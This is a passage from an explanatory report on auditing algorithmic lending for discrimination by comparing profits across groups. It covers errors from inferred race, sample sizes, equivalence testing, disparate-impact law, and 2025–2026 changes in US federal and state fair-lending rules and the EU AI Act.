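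The measured gap is 3.9 points when the true gap is 6, a shrinkage that statisticians call attenuation. The multiplier is 0.70 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.65, so an auditor who knew both accuracy rates could divide the measured gap by 0.65 to recover the true one. This correction works only if labeling errors are unrelated to outcomes, meaning that members of A whom the auditor mistakes for B repay as often as other members of A. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that regressions with several racial groups have the same problem, because each group's estimate becomes a mixture of the true figures for all the groups.

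The shrinkage can be large. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications for small-business loans on an online marketplace. When they classified applicants' race with BISG, the approval rate for Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points lower than for others. When they used LinkedIn photographs instead, the gap was 2.3 points. Photographs are also an imperfect measure of race, but in a second set of loans, for which borrowers had stated their race, the photograph classifications had a correlation of 0.87 with the stated race, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

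Coots and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Chernenko and Scharfstein, which suggests that studies that infer race may significantly understate disparities. If so, the true profit gaps at the fintech platform are larger than the measured ones.

Greenwald and colleagues also point out that a lender can exploit the errors. If it knows regulators use BISG, it can approve more applicants whose names and addresses suggest they are Black, whether or not they are. The measured gap then narrows more than the true one.

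### When wrong labels exaggerate a gap

Errors in BISG are often related to outcomes, because the method relies on addresses and richer areas differ from poorer ones in many ways. Suppose an auditor has only addresses. The north of a city has 900 borrowers from A and 100 from B, and the south has 300 from A and 700 from B. The true repayment gap is 5 points in A's favour, and it could arise in two ways:

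- *Place.* In the north 90 percent of borrowers repay and in the south 82 percent, whatever their group.
- *Group.* In both areas, 90 percent of A's borrowers repay and 85 percent of B's.

| Cause of the 5-point gap | Single most likely group | Probability weights | Regression on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 8.0 points | 5.0 points | 13.3 points |
| Group | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |

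The single-label method treats everyone in the north as A and everyone in the south as B. If place causes the gap, this method exaggerates the gap, because the members of A it mislabels live in the south and repay less often than the rest of A. Weighting gives the right answer in that case but badly understates the gap if group is the cause. The last method fits a line relating repayment to the probability of belonging to B, then estimates the gap as the difference in predicted repayment between probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. This estimate is correct only if group is the cause.

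No method is right in both rows, and the auditor cannot tell from addresses and repayments which row applies. McCartan and colleagues show that weights understate a gap between two groups whenever it runs in the same direction for every combination of surname and place. Weights can exaggerate the gap if it tends to run the other way among people with the same surname and address. Xin and colleagues report that two earlier mortgage studies found larger racial gaps with BISG than with applicants' stated race, while other studies found smaller ones.

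Newer methods rely more on surnames. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) recommends the regression but suggests leaving out addresses where place itself affects the outcome. McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. They tested it on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

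BIRDiE did less well in a broader comparison. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) measured how often each racial group borrowed from fintech lenders, using 267,212 pandemic-relief loans to businesses whose owners had stated their race. BIRDiE came close to the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic owners but was less accurate for gaps involving Asian owners, perhaps because Asian surnames also reveal the country a family came from. BISG got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian owners wrong. If an outcome test had the same error, an auditor would misidentify which group the lender favoured.

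An auditor who rejects all these assumptions can calculate bounds on the gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that inferred race generally yields a range of possible gaps. In the first row of the table, B's repayment rate could be anywhere from 35 points below A's to 23 points above it. Surnames would narrow this range because they bring many borrowers' probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent.

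### Waiting for loans to mature

A lender learns what a three-year loan earned only after three years. The loans in the fintech audit date from 2019, so their last payments fell due in 2022, and the pandemic came in between. If men lost a larger share of their income in the pandemic than women did, loans to men would have earned less even if the lender had judged everyone's risk correctly in 2019. A larger sample from 2019 would not solve this, because all the loans would cover the same three years. The auditor would need loans from several years.

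Measuring outcomes before loans mature can give the wrong answer. Suppose borrowers owe three yearly payments of 45 on a loan of 100. In group A, 6 percent never pay anything and the rest pay in full. In group B, everyone makes the first payment, but 20 percent then stop. After one year, group B has no defaults and looks like the better risk. After three years, the lender has collected an average of 126.9 per loan from group A and only 117 from group B.

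Mixing old and new loans causes a similar error. If 1 percent of each group's original borrowers default every quarter, 12 percent of a group with three-year-old loans will have defaulted, compared with 4 percent of a group with one-year-old loans. A lender that has recently begun to attract more applicants from group B will therefore seem to have safer borrowers in that group. The auditor should compare loans made in the same months and follow them for the same length of time.

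The company may also have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Yu and Saint-Jacques note that newer versions of LinkedIn's job notifications may have a different objective from the version they audited. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, advise auditors of insurance prices to record the model version with every quote, and a lender could do the same with every application.

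An auditor can still use a finished set of loans to partly test the new model, by running the old applications through it and checking whether borrowers with the same new score repaid at the same rate in each group. This works only for people the old model approved. If the new model accepts anyone else, the auditor must wait again for their loans to finish.

### How many cases the cutoff test needs

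The test at the cutoff uses only approved cases in a narrow band of scores, so it can run short of data even at a large lender. Suppose about 85 percent of borrowers in the band repay, and an auditor wants to detect a gap of 3 percentage points in repayment rates between two groups of equal size. The auditor uses the usual 5 percent significance level and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the gap is real.

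1. The variance of a single outcome is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With n borrowers per group, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.1275 / n), or √(0.255 / n).
2. A significant result requires a measured gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of reaching that, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all.
3. Setting 0.03 = 2.80 × √(0.255 / n) gives n = 0.255 × (2.80 / 0.03)², or about 2,200 borrowers per group.

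Halving the gap an auditor wants to detect quadruples the number of borrowers needed. A gap of 6 points requires about 560 borrowers per group, and a gap of 1 point requires 20,000. For a gap of 3 points, the auditor needs about 4,400 borrowers in all if the groups are equal in size, but about 12,300 if B makes up a tenth of the band. Wrong labels also increase the number needed because they shrink the measured gap. At the accuracy rates in the earlier example, a true gap of 3 points appears as 1.95, and the auditor needs about 5,300 borrowers under each label.

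The fintech platform's 79,251 loans would have been too few for this test. An estimated 10.4 percent of its borrowers were Black. If they were spread evenly across the scores, the tenth of loans closest to the cutoff would include about 820 of them. At a repayment rate of 85 percent, the smallest gap in repayment that an auditor could reliably detect between them and the other borrowers in that tenth would be about 3.7 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for the same labelling errors.

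Widening the band increases the sample but adds borrowers who are further from the cutoff. Suppose the band from 0.85 to 0.87 holds 2,200 borrowers per group, and extending it to 0.89 doubles that number. If the gap is 3 points throughout, power rises from 80 to about 98 percent. If the score is wrong only below 0.87, the average gap in the wider band is 1.5 points and power falls to about 50 percent. Adjusting for score in the regression does not prevent this, because it corrects for differences in the borrowers' scores, not for a gap that shrinks as scores rise.

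The auditor could instead keep the band narrow and collect loans over a longer period, if the lender has not changed its model in the meantime. Huang and Hooker advise fixing all such choices before looking at the data. Otherwise an auditor could try several bands and report the one that gives the preferred answer.

### Why finding no gap does not show that there is none

Suppose an auditor has 500 borrowers per group in the band and measures a gap of 1 point. The standard error is about 2.3 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from -3.4 to 5.4 points. The lender could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data would also fit a gap of 5 points. A lender with few loans is especially likely to get such a result, however inaccurate its score is.

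Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million borrowers per group, a gap of 0.2 points would be highly statistically significant, although few people would care about it.

Huang and Hooker propose equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to establish that two medicines work alike. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as 2 points either way. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval (here a 90 percent interval) lies within the tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as insufficient information. The audit of 500 borrowers per group has an interval from −2.7 to 4.7 points, so it provides insufficient information.

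This rule gives the lender a reason to supply more data, whereas having too little helps it pass a conventional test. But even if the true gap were zero, the auditor would need about 5,500 borrowers per group for an 80 percent chance of a pass. Using inferred race can also produce a false pass. With the labelling errors above, a measured gap of 1.5 points corresponds to a true gap of 2.3, so a lender that exceeds the tolerance would pass if the sample were large enough to estimate the measured gap precisely.

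## What a profit gap means in law, and what remedy it supports

A profit gap alone does not establish that a lender broke the law, however precisely an auditor measures it. US courts have recognised two kinds of unlawful discrimination in lending. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or gender. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that has unequal effects without an adequate justification. The main statutes are the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers credit in general. In 2026 several federal agencies adopted the view that ECOA forbids only disparate treatment, so the legal weight of a profit gap now depends on who brings the case and where.

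### From a profit gap to a legal claim

The table applies the profit test and the two legal categories to four lenders that set prices by risk.

| How the lender treats group B | Profit gap | Legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Charges B more out of dislike | Yes | Disparate treatment |
| Uses group membership to price risk accurately | No | Disparate treatment |
| Uses a blind score that overestimates B's risk | Yes | Possibly disparate impact |
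| Uses a blind score that is accurate for both groups | No | None, if price differences reflect creditworthiness |

Dislike of a group and an inaccurate score that ignores group membership can produce the same profit gap, but only in the first case does the lender treat people differently because of their group. A lender that uses group membership to make accurate predictions breaks the law without creating a gap. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's inputs or the company's internal messages.

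A disparate-impact claim doesn't require evidence of intent. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes how such cases proceed in employment law, and lending cases have begun in much the same way.

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group, usually with statistics.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
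3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

A profit gap is unusual evidence for the opening step. On the fintech platform that Coots and colleagues audited, women and men paid almost the same rate, so a comparison of prices would not support a woman's claim. She would argue instead that women were safer borrowers and should have paid less. Black borrowers did pay more than white borrowers, but if they sued, the profit comparison would help the lender, because the extra interest did not cover the extra defaults.

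The plaintiff also has to identify the practice that causes the disparity, and a profit gap is only a result. The comparison of default rates among people who paid the same rate would be more useful, because it points to the lender's score. Finding an alternative is harder still. The obvious one, a model that uses race and gender, would itself be disparate treatment, so the plaintiff would need to find a model that uses neither and has a smaller gap.

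### Why creditworthiness is the accepted justification

Coots and colleagues write that courts have accepted only the applicant's creditworthiness as a business justification for unequal lending outcomes. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), a federal court required lenders to show that a practice had a "manifest relationship" to creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), another court refused to accept "market forces" as a reason for charging African American borrowers more than white ones. Under that defence, a lender could charge more wherever people had few other places to borrow. Nobody has yet litigated the point for algorithmic pricing, but Coots and colleagues expect the same principle to apply.

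However, a loan's profit can depend on more than the borrower's creditworthiness. Suppose members of one group tend to repay early, which leaves the lender less time to recover its processing costs, and it charges them more to compensate. Its profit after costs is then equal across groups. But early repayment does not indicate poor credit, so under the wording of these cases the lender might have no justification for the higher charge.

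Conversely, a US lender that repeated the British lender's mistake could argue that its staff judged everyone by the risk of early default. That risk is a measure of creditworthiness, even if using it led staff to refuse immigrants who would have been profitable.

### Approval ratios and the four-fifths rule

Companies check approval rates more often than profits. Under the four-fifths rule, a practice is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer selects 67 percent of Black applicants and 90 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 74 percent.

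Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for deciding which employment tests deserved scrutiny, and they said it did not apply to individual complaints. It has never been law, and courts have generally treated a ratio below 80 percent as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women. One had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten of each. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men. Even at the larger firm the evidence is modest, since a conventional significance test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

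The running example shows a problem with the ratio that more data would not fix. With accurate scores and one cutoff for both groups, the lender has a ratio of 75 percent and fails the rule. If it raised only A's cutoff, to 0.95, it would approve 60 percent of each group and have a perfect ratio despite holding A to a higher standard. However, the ratio easily detects the faulty identity check that rejected half of B's qualified applicants at random, which no outcome test detected. In that case, approval rates of 80 and 30 percent give a ratio of 38 percent.

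### Regression audits of prices

A regression audit compares the prices charged to customers with the same recorded risk. Huang and Hooker applied this method to quoted premiums from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and every insurer failed the audit. After adjustment for risk and geography, customers in minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 more per year than those in white zip codes.

They also tested for proxy discrimination, which occurs when a permitted input partly stands in for race. The auditor runs the price regression without race and then with it. If the weight on the permitted input changes, some of its apparent effect was really an effect of race. To judge whether the change could be due to chance, the auditor needs its variance:

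Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2 Cov(b₁, b₂),

where b₁ and b₂ are the two estimates of the weight. Standard practice leaves out the last term, as if the two regressions were independent. But both use the same customers and the same prices, so the estimates rise and fall together. Suppose each has a standard error of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. The usual formula gives the change a standard error of 1.41, when the correct figure is 0.20. A change of 0.5 would then look like noise although it is two and a half standard errors from zero.

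In Illinois, the standard formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to flag 16. Huang and Hooker use these results to illustrate their method, not to judge any insurer, because the data describe zip codes instead of individual customers and rely on estimates of race.

A regression audit needs only quotes, so an auditor can run it years before anyone knows which customers were profitable, but it assumes that the recorded measure of risk is correct. Comparing premiums with the claims insurers later paid would show whether the extra $34 to $158 added to profit or covered extra claims.

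The next table compares the three methods for a lender that prices by risk, assuming that the price regression adjusts for every input the lender uses.

| Situation | Approval ratio | Price regression | Profit comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refusals of one group's good applicants | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Accurate use of race to set prices | Misses it if approvals are equal | Flags it | Misses it |
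| Blind score that is wrong about one group | Can miss it | Misses it | Flags it |
| Accurate blind score, but one group is riskier | May raise a false alarm | No gap | No gap |

### Why removing a proxy can widen a profit gap

A lender that fixes the problem one audit found may fail another. Suppose a city's borrowers are split evenly between north and south. Group A makes up 90 percent of borrowers in the north and group B the other 10 percent, and these shares are reversed in the south. In both areas, 90 percent of A and 80 percent of B repay. The lender wants to get back an average of 108 on each one-year loan of 100, and defaulters pay nothing.

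| What the model uses | Average amount owed, A and B | Lender's return, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither area nor group | 127.1 and 127.1 | 14.4% and 1.6% |
| Area | 122.5 and 132.1 | 10.3% and 5.7% |
| Group | 120.0 and 135.0 | 8.0% and 8.0% |

Area predicts repayment here only because it stands in for group membership, so a test for proxy discrimination would flag it. If the lender removes area, everyone pays the same price, but the gap in returns grows from 4.6 to 12.7 points. Using group membership directly closes the gap but is disparate treatment.

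A new input that explained why B's members default more often could help on both counts, but Coots and colleagues doubt that lenders will easily find one. A lender could also build several blind models of similar accuracy and choose the one with the smallest gap. That model would not use an applicant's race, but an agency opposed to any racial balancing might object to how the lender chose it.

US law makes an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders direct credit to groups that have had trouble getting it. These programmes could not justify the correction at the fintech platform, because an aware model would have charged Black borrowers more. They might in principle have helped women, but the federal government is now discouraging them. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies withdrew guidance in August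 2026 that had encouraged lenders to offer them.

### Equal risk, blindness or access to credit

If a lender has confirmed a profit gap and cannot find a better model that doesn't use race or gender, whether it should be allowed to use them depends on the purpose of fair lending.

The argument for equal prices at equal risk is that a model can overcharge one group even when it leaves out group membership. In the example, A's members owe 127.1 when their risk justifies 120, and the difference subsidises B. Coots and colleagues argue that excluding protected characteristics was a natural rule when the danger was a loan officer's discretion, but can produce unfair prices when a model sets them. Charging equal prices at equal risk would raise prices for Black borrowers on this platform and lower them at a lender whose score exaggerated their risk, so it does not consistently favour one group.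 The main objection is that a group average describes individuals poorly, since a member of B who repays everything would still owe 135 because of other members' defaults.

The case for blindness begins with that objection. Two people with identical files should not pay different prices because of how strangers who share their race behaved. A blind rule is also easy to check, since an inspector can read the list of inputs. A rule that allowed lenders to use race "when accurate" would depend on the lender's own estimates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, adds a constitutional argument in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The statement draws on a 2009 opinion by Justice Scalia, who reasoned that a government forbidden to discriminate by race cannot require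 private companies to do it instead.

A practical argument also supports race-blind models. The race-aware model in the fintech audit relied on estimates of race, so a lender that adopted such a model would charge some white borrowers more because they had a surname common among Black Americans and lived in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

People who judge a system by access to credit care more about who gets to borrow than about whether each price is accurate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that unequal access, especially to mortgages, keeps communities of color from building wealth at the same rate as white Californians. A refusal can also make later refusals more likely, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a repayment record. On this view, the fintech gap needs no correction. Loans to Black borrowers still earned more than the lender's average target, and an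 aware model would have made credit more expensive and harder to get for them. Critics object that other borrowers may pay for the difference, and that a cheap loan is little help to someone who will default on it.

For the fintech platform, the case for a race-blind score is stronger than the case against it. Correcting a gap of a few dollars a month would mean charging people based on their estimated race, and would barely improve the score's ability to distinguish defaulters from repayers. The case for blindness would be much weaker if the gap were large and the blind score overcharged a group that the law was meant to protect.

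### US law in December 2026

The federal government began retreating from disparate impact in April 2025, when an executive order told agencies to avoid relying on it as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then planned to close, by the end of September 2025, its pending cases based solely on disparate impact, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025). The workers in those cases could still sue.

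In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended ECOA's Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026, to provide that ECOA does not support disparate-impact claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that the old rule had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB had already changed its practice before the amendment. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the agency said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which a profit gap does not provide.

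The Justice Department endorsed the same reading of ECOA in a legal opinion of June 12, 2026. On August 7 the FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims, and it agreed to relax some compliance duties in earlier settlements with car dealers. It will still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA, and it says investigators can examine whether a neutral policy has a hidden motive. A profit gap found by an auditor might prompt such an inquiry but would not be enough to complete it.

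The FTC's policy statement also criticizes inferring race from surnames and addresses, citing the method's high error rates for minorities. The criticism is fair, but an auditor cannot test most consumer loans without some estimate of race.

None of this repeals the statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the CFPB. The FTC concedes that some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but argues that those courts never applied the Supreme Court's 2015 test for reading such statutes. The Court set out that test in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, where it accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and an agency cannot overrule that decision.

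Profit-based audits work best for unsecured personal loans, where the legal basis for disparate impact is most contested. That basis is firmest for mortgages, but government guarantees and early repayment make mortgage profits hard to interpret.

### State law

The FTC's statement does not override state law, and some states are moving the other way. Illinois has created its own disparate impact claim for credit decisions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026). The state's human rights investigators can act alongside its financial regulators. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* also lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

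A California bill, AB 801 (the California Fair Lending Examination Act), would go further by requiring the state's financial regulator to examine certain lenders for compliance with discrimination law at least once every four years. According to the digest on CalMatters, the examinations would cover only mortgage lending and the findings would be confidential, so borrowers and researchers would not see them.

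The Assembly took its last recorded vote on August 26, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB801*. The bill is not among the signed Assembly bills in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026). That list covers only one day's announcement, so Newsom may have signed the bill at another time, vetoed it or let it become law without a signature. Its final status is worth checking before relying on it.

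### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software used to detect fraud. Developers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Lenders that use such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Act does not require anyone to compare profits or repayment between groups, but it allows developers to process data on ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That data could give a European auditor better group labels than most US lenders have.

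The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The date that applies to lenders depends on whether and in what form that proposal was adopted.

### Who can still run a profit-based audit

The calculation requires only each loan's payments and the borrower's actual or estimated group. It is harder to determine who can get the records and act on the result.

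| Who | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | Compare returns at any time | Cannot lawfully use race or gender to correct the prices |
| CFPB and FTC | Investigate intentional discrimination | A profit gap alone does not establish intent |
| State agencies | Enforce state law, including disparate impact in Illinois | Powers and coverage vary by state |
| Borrowers | Sue, and seek the lender's records in court | Courts may adopt the new reading of ECOA |
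| Researchers | Publish an independent audit | Need the lender's cooperation |

Lenders have some reason to keep testing, because an inaccurate score costs them money and federal policy may change again. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *As Feds Retreat, California Boosts Fair-Lending Enforcement* (2026), Chris Willis, a lawyer who advises financial companies, says lenders know what might happen under the next Democratic president. He therefore expects the California bill to change little.

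In a voluntary audit, the lender can keep an unwelcome result private. It can also choose what outsiders see, as the fintech platform did when it withheld the risk score that Coots and colleagues most needed to explain the gap.
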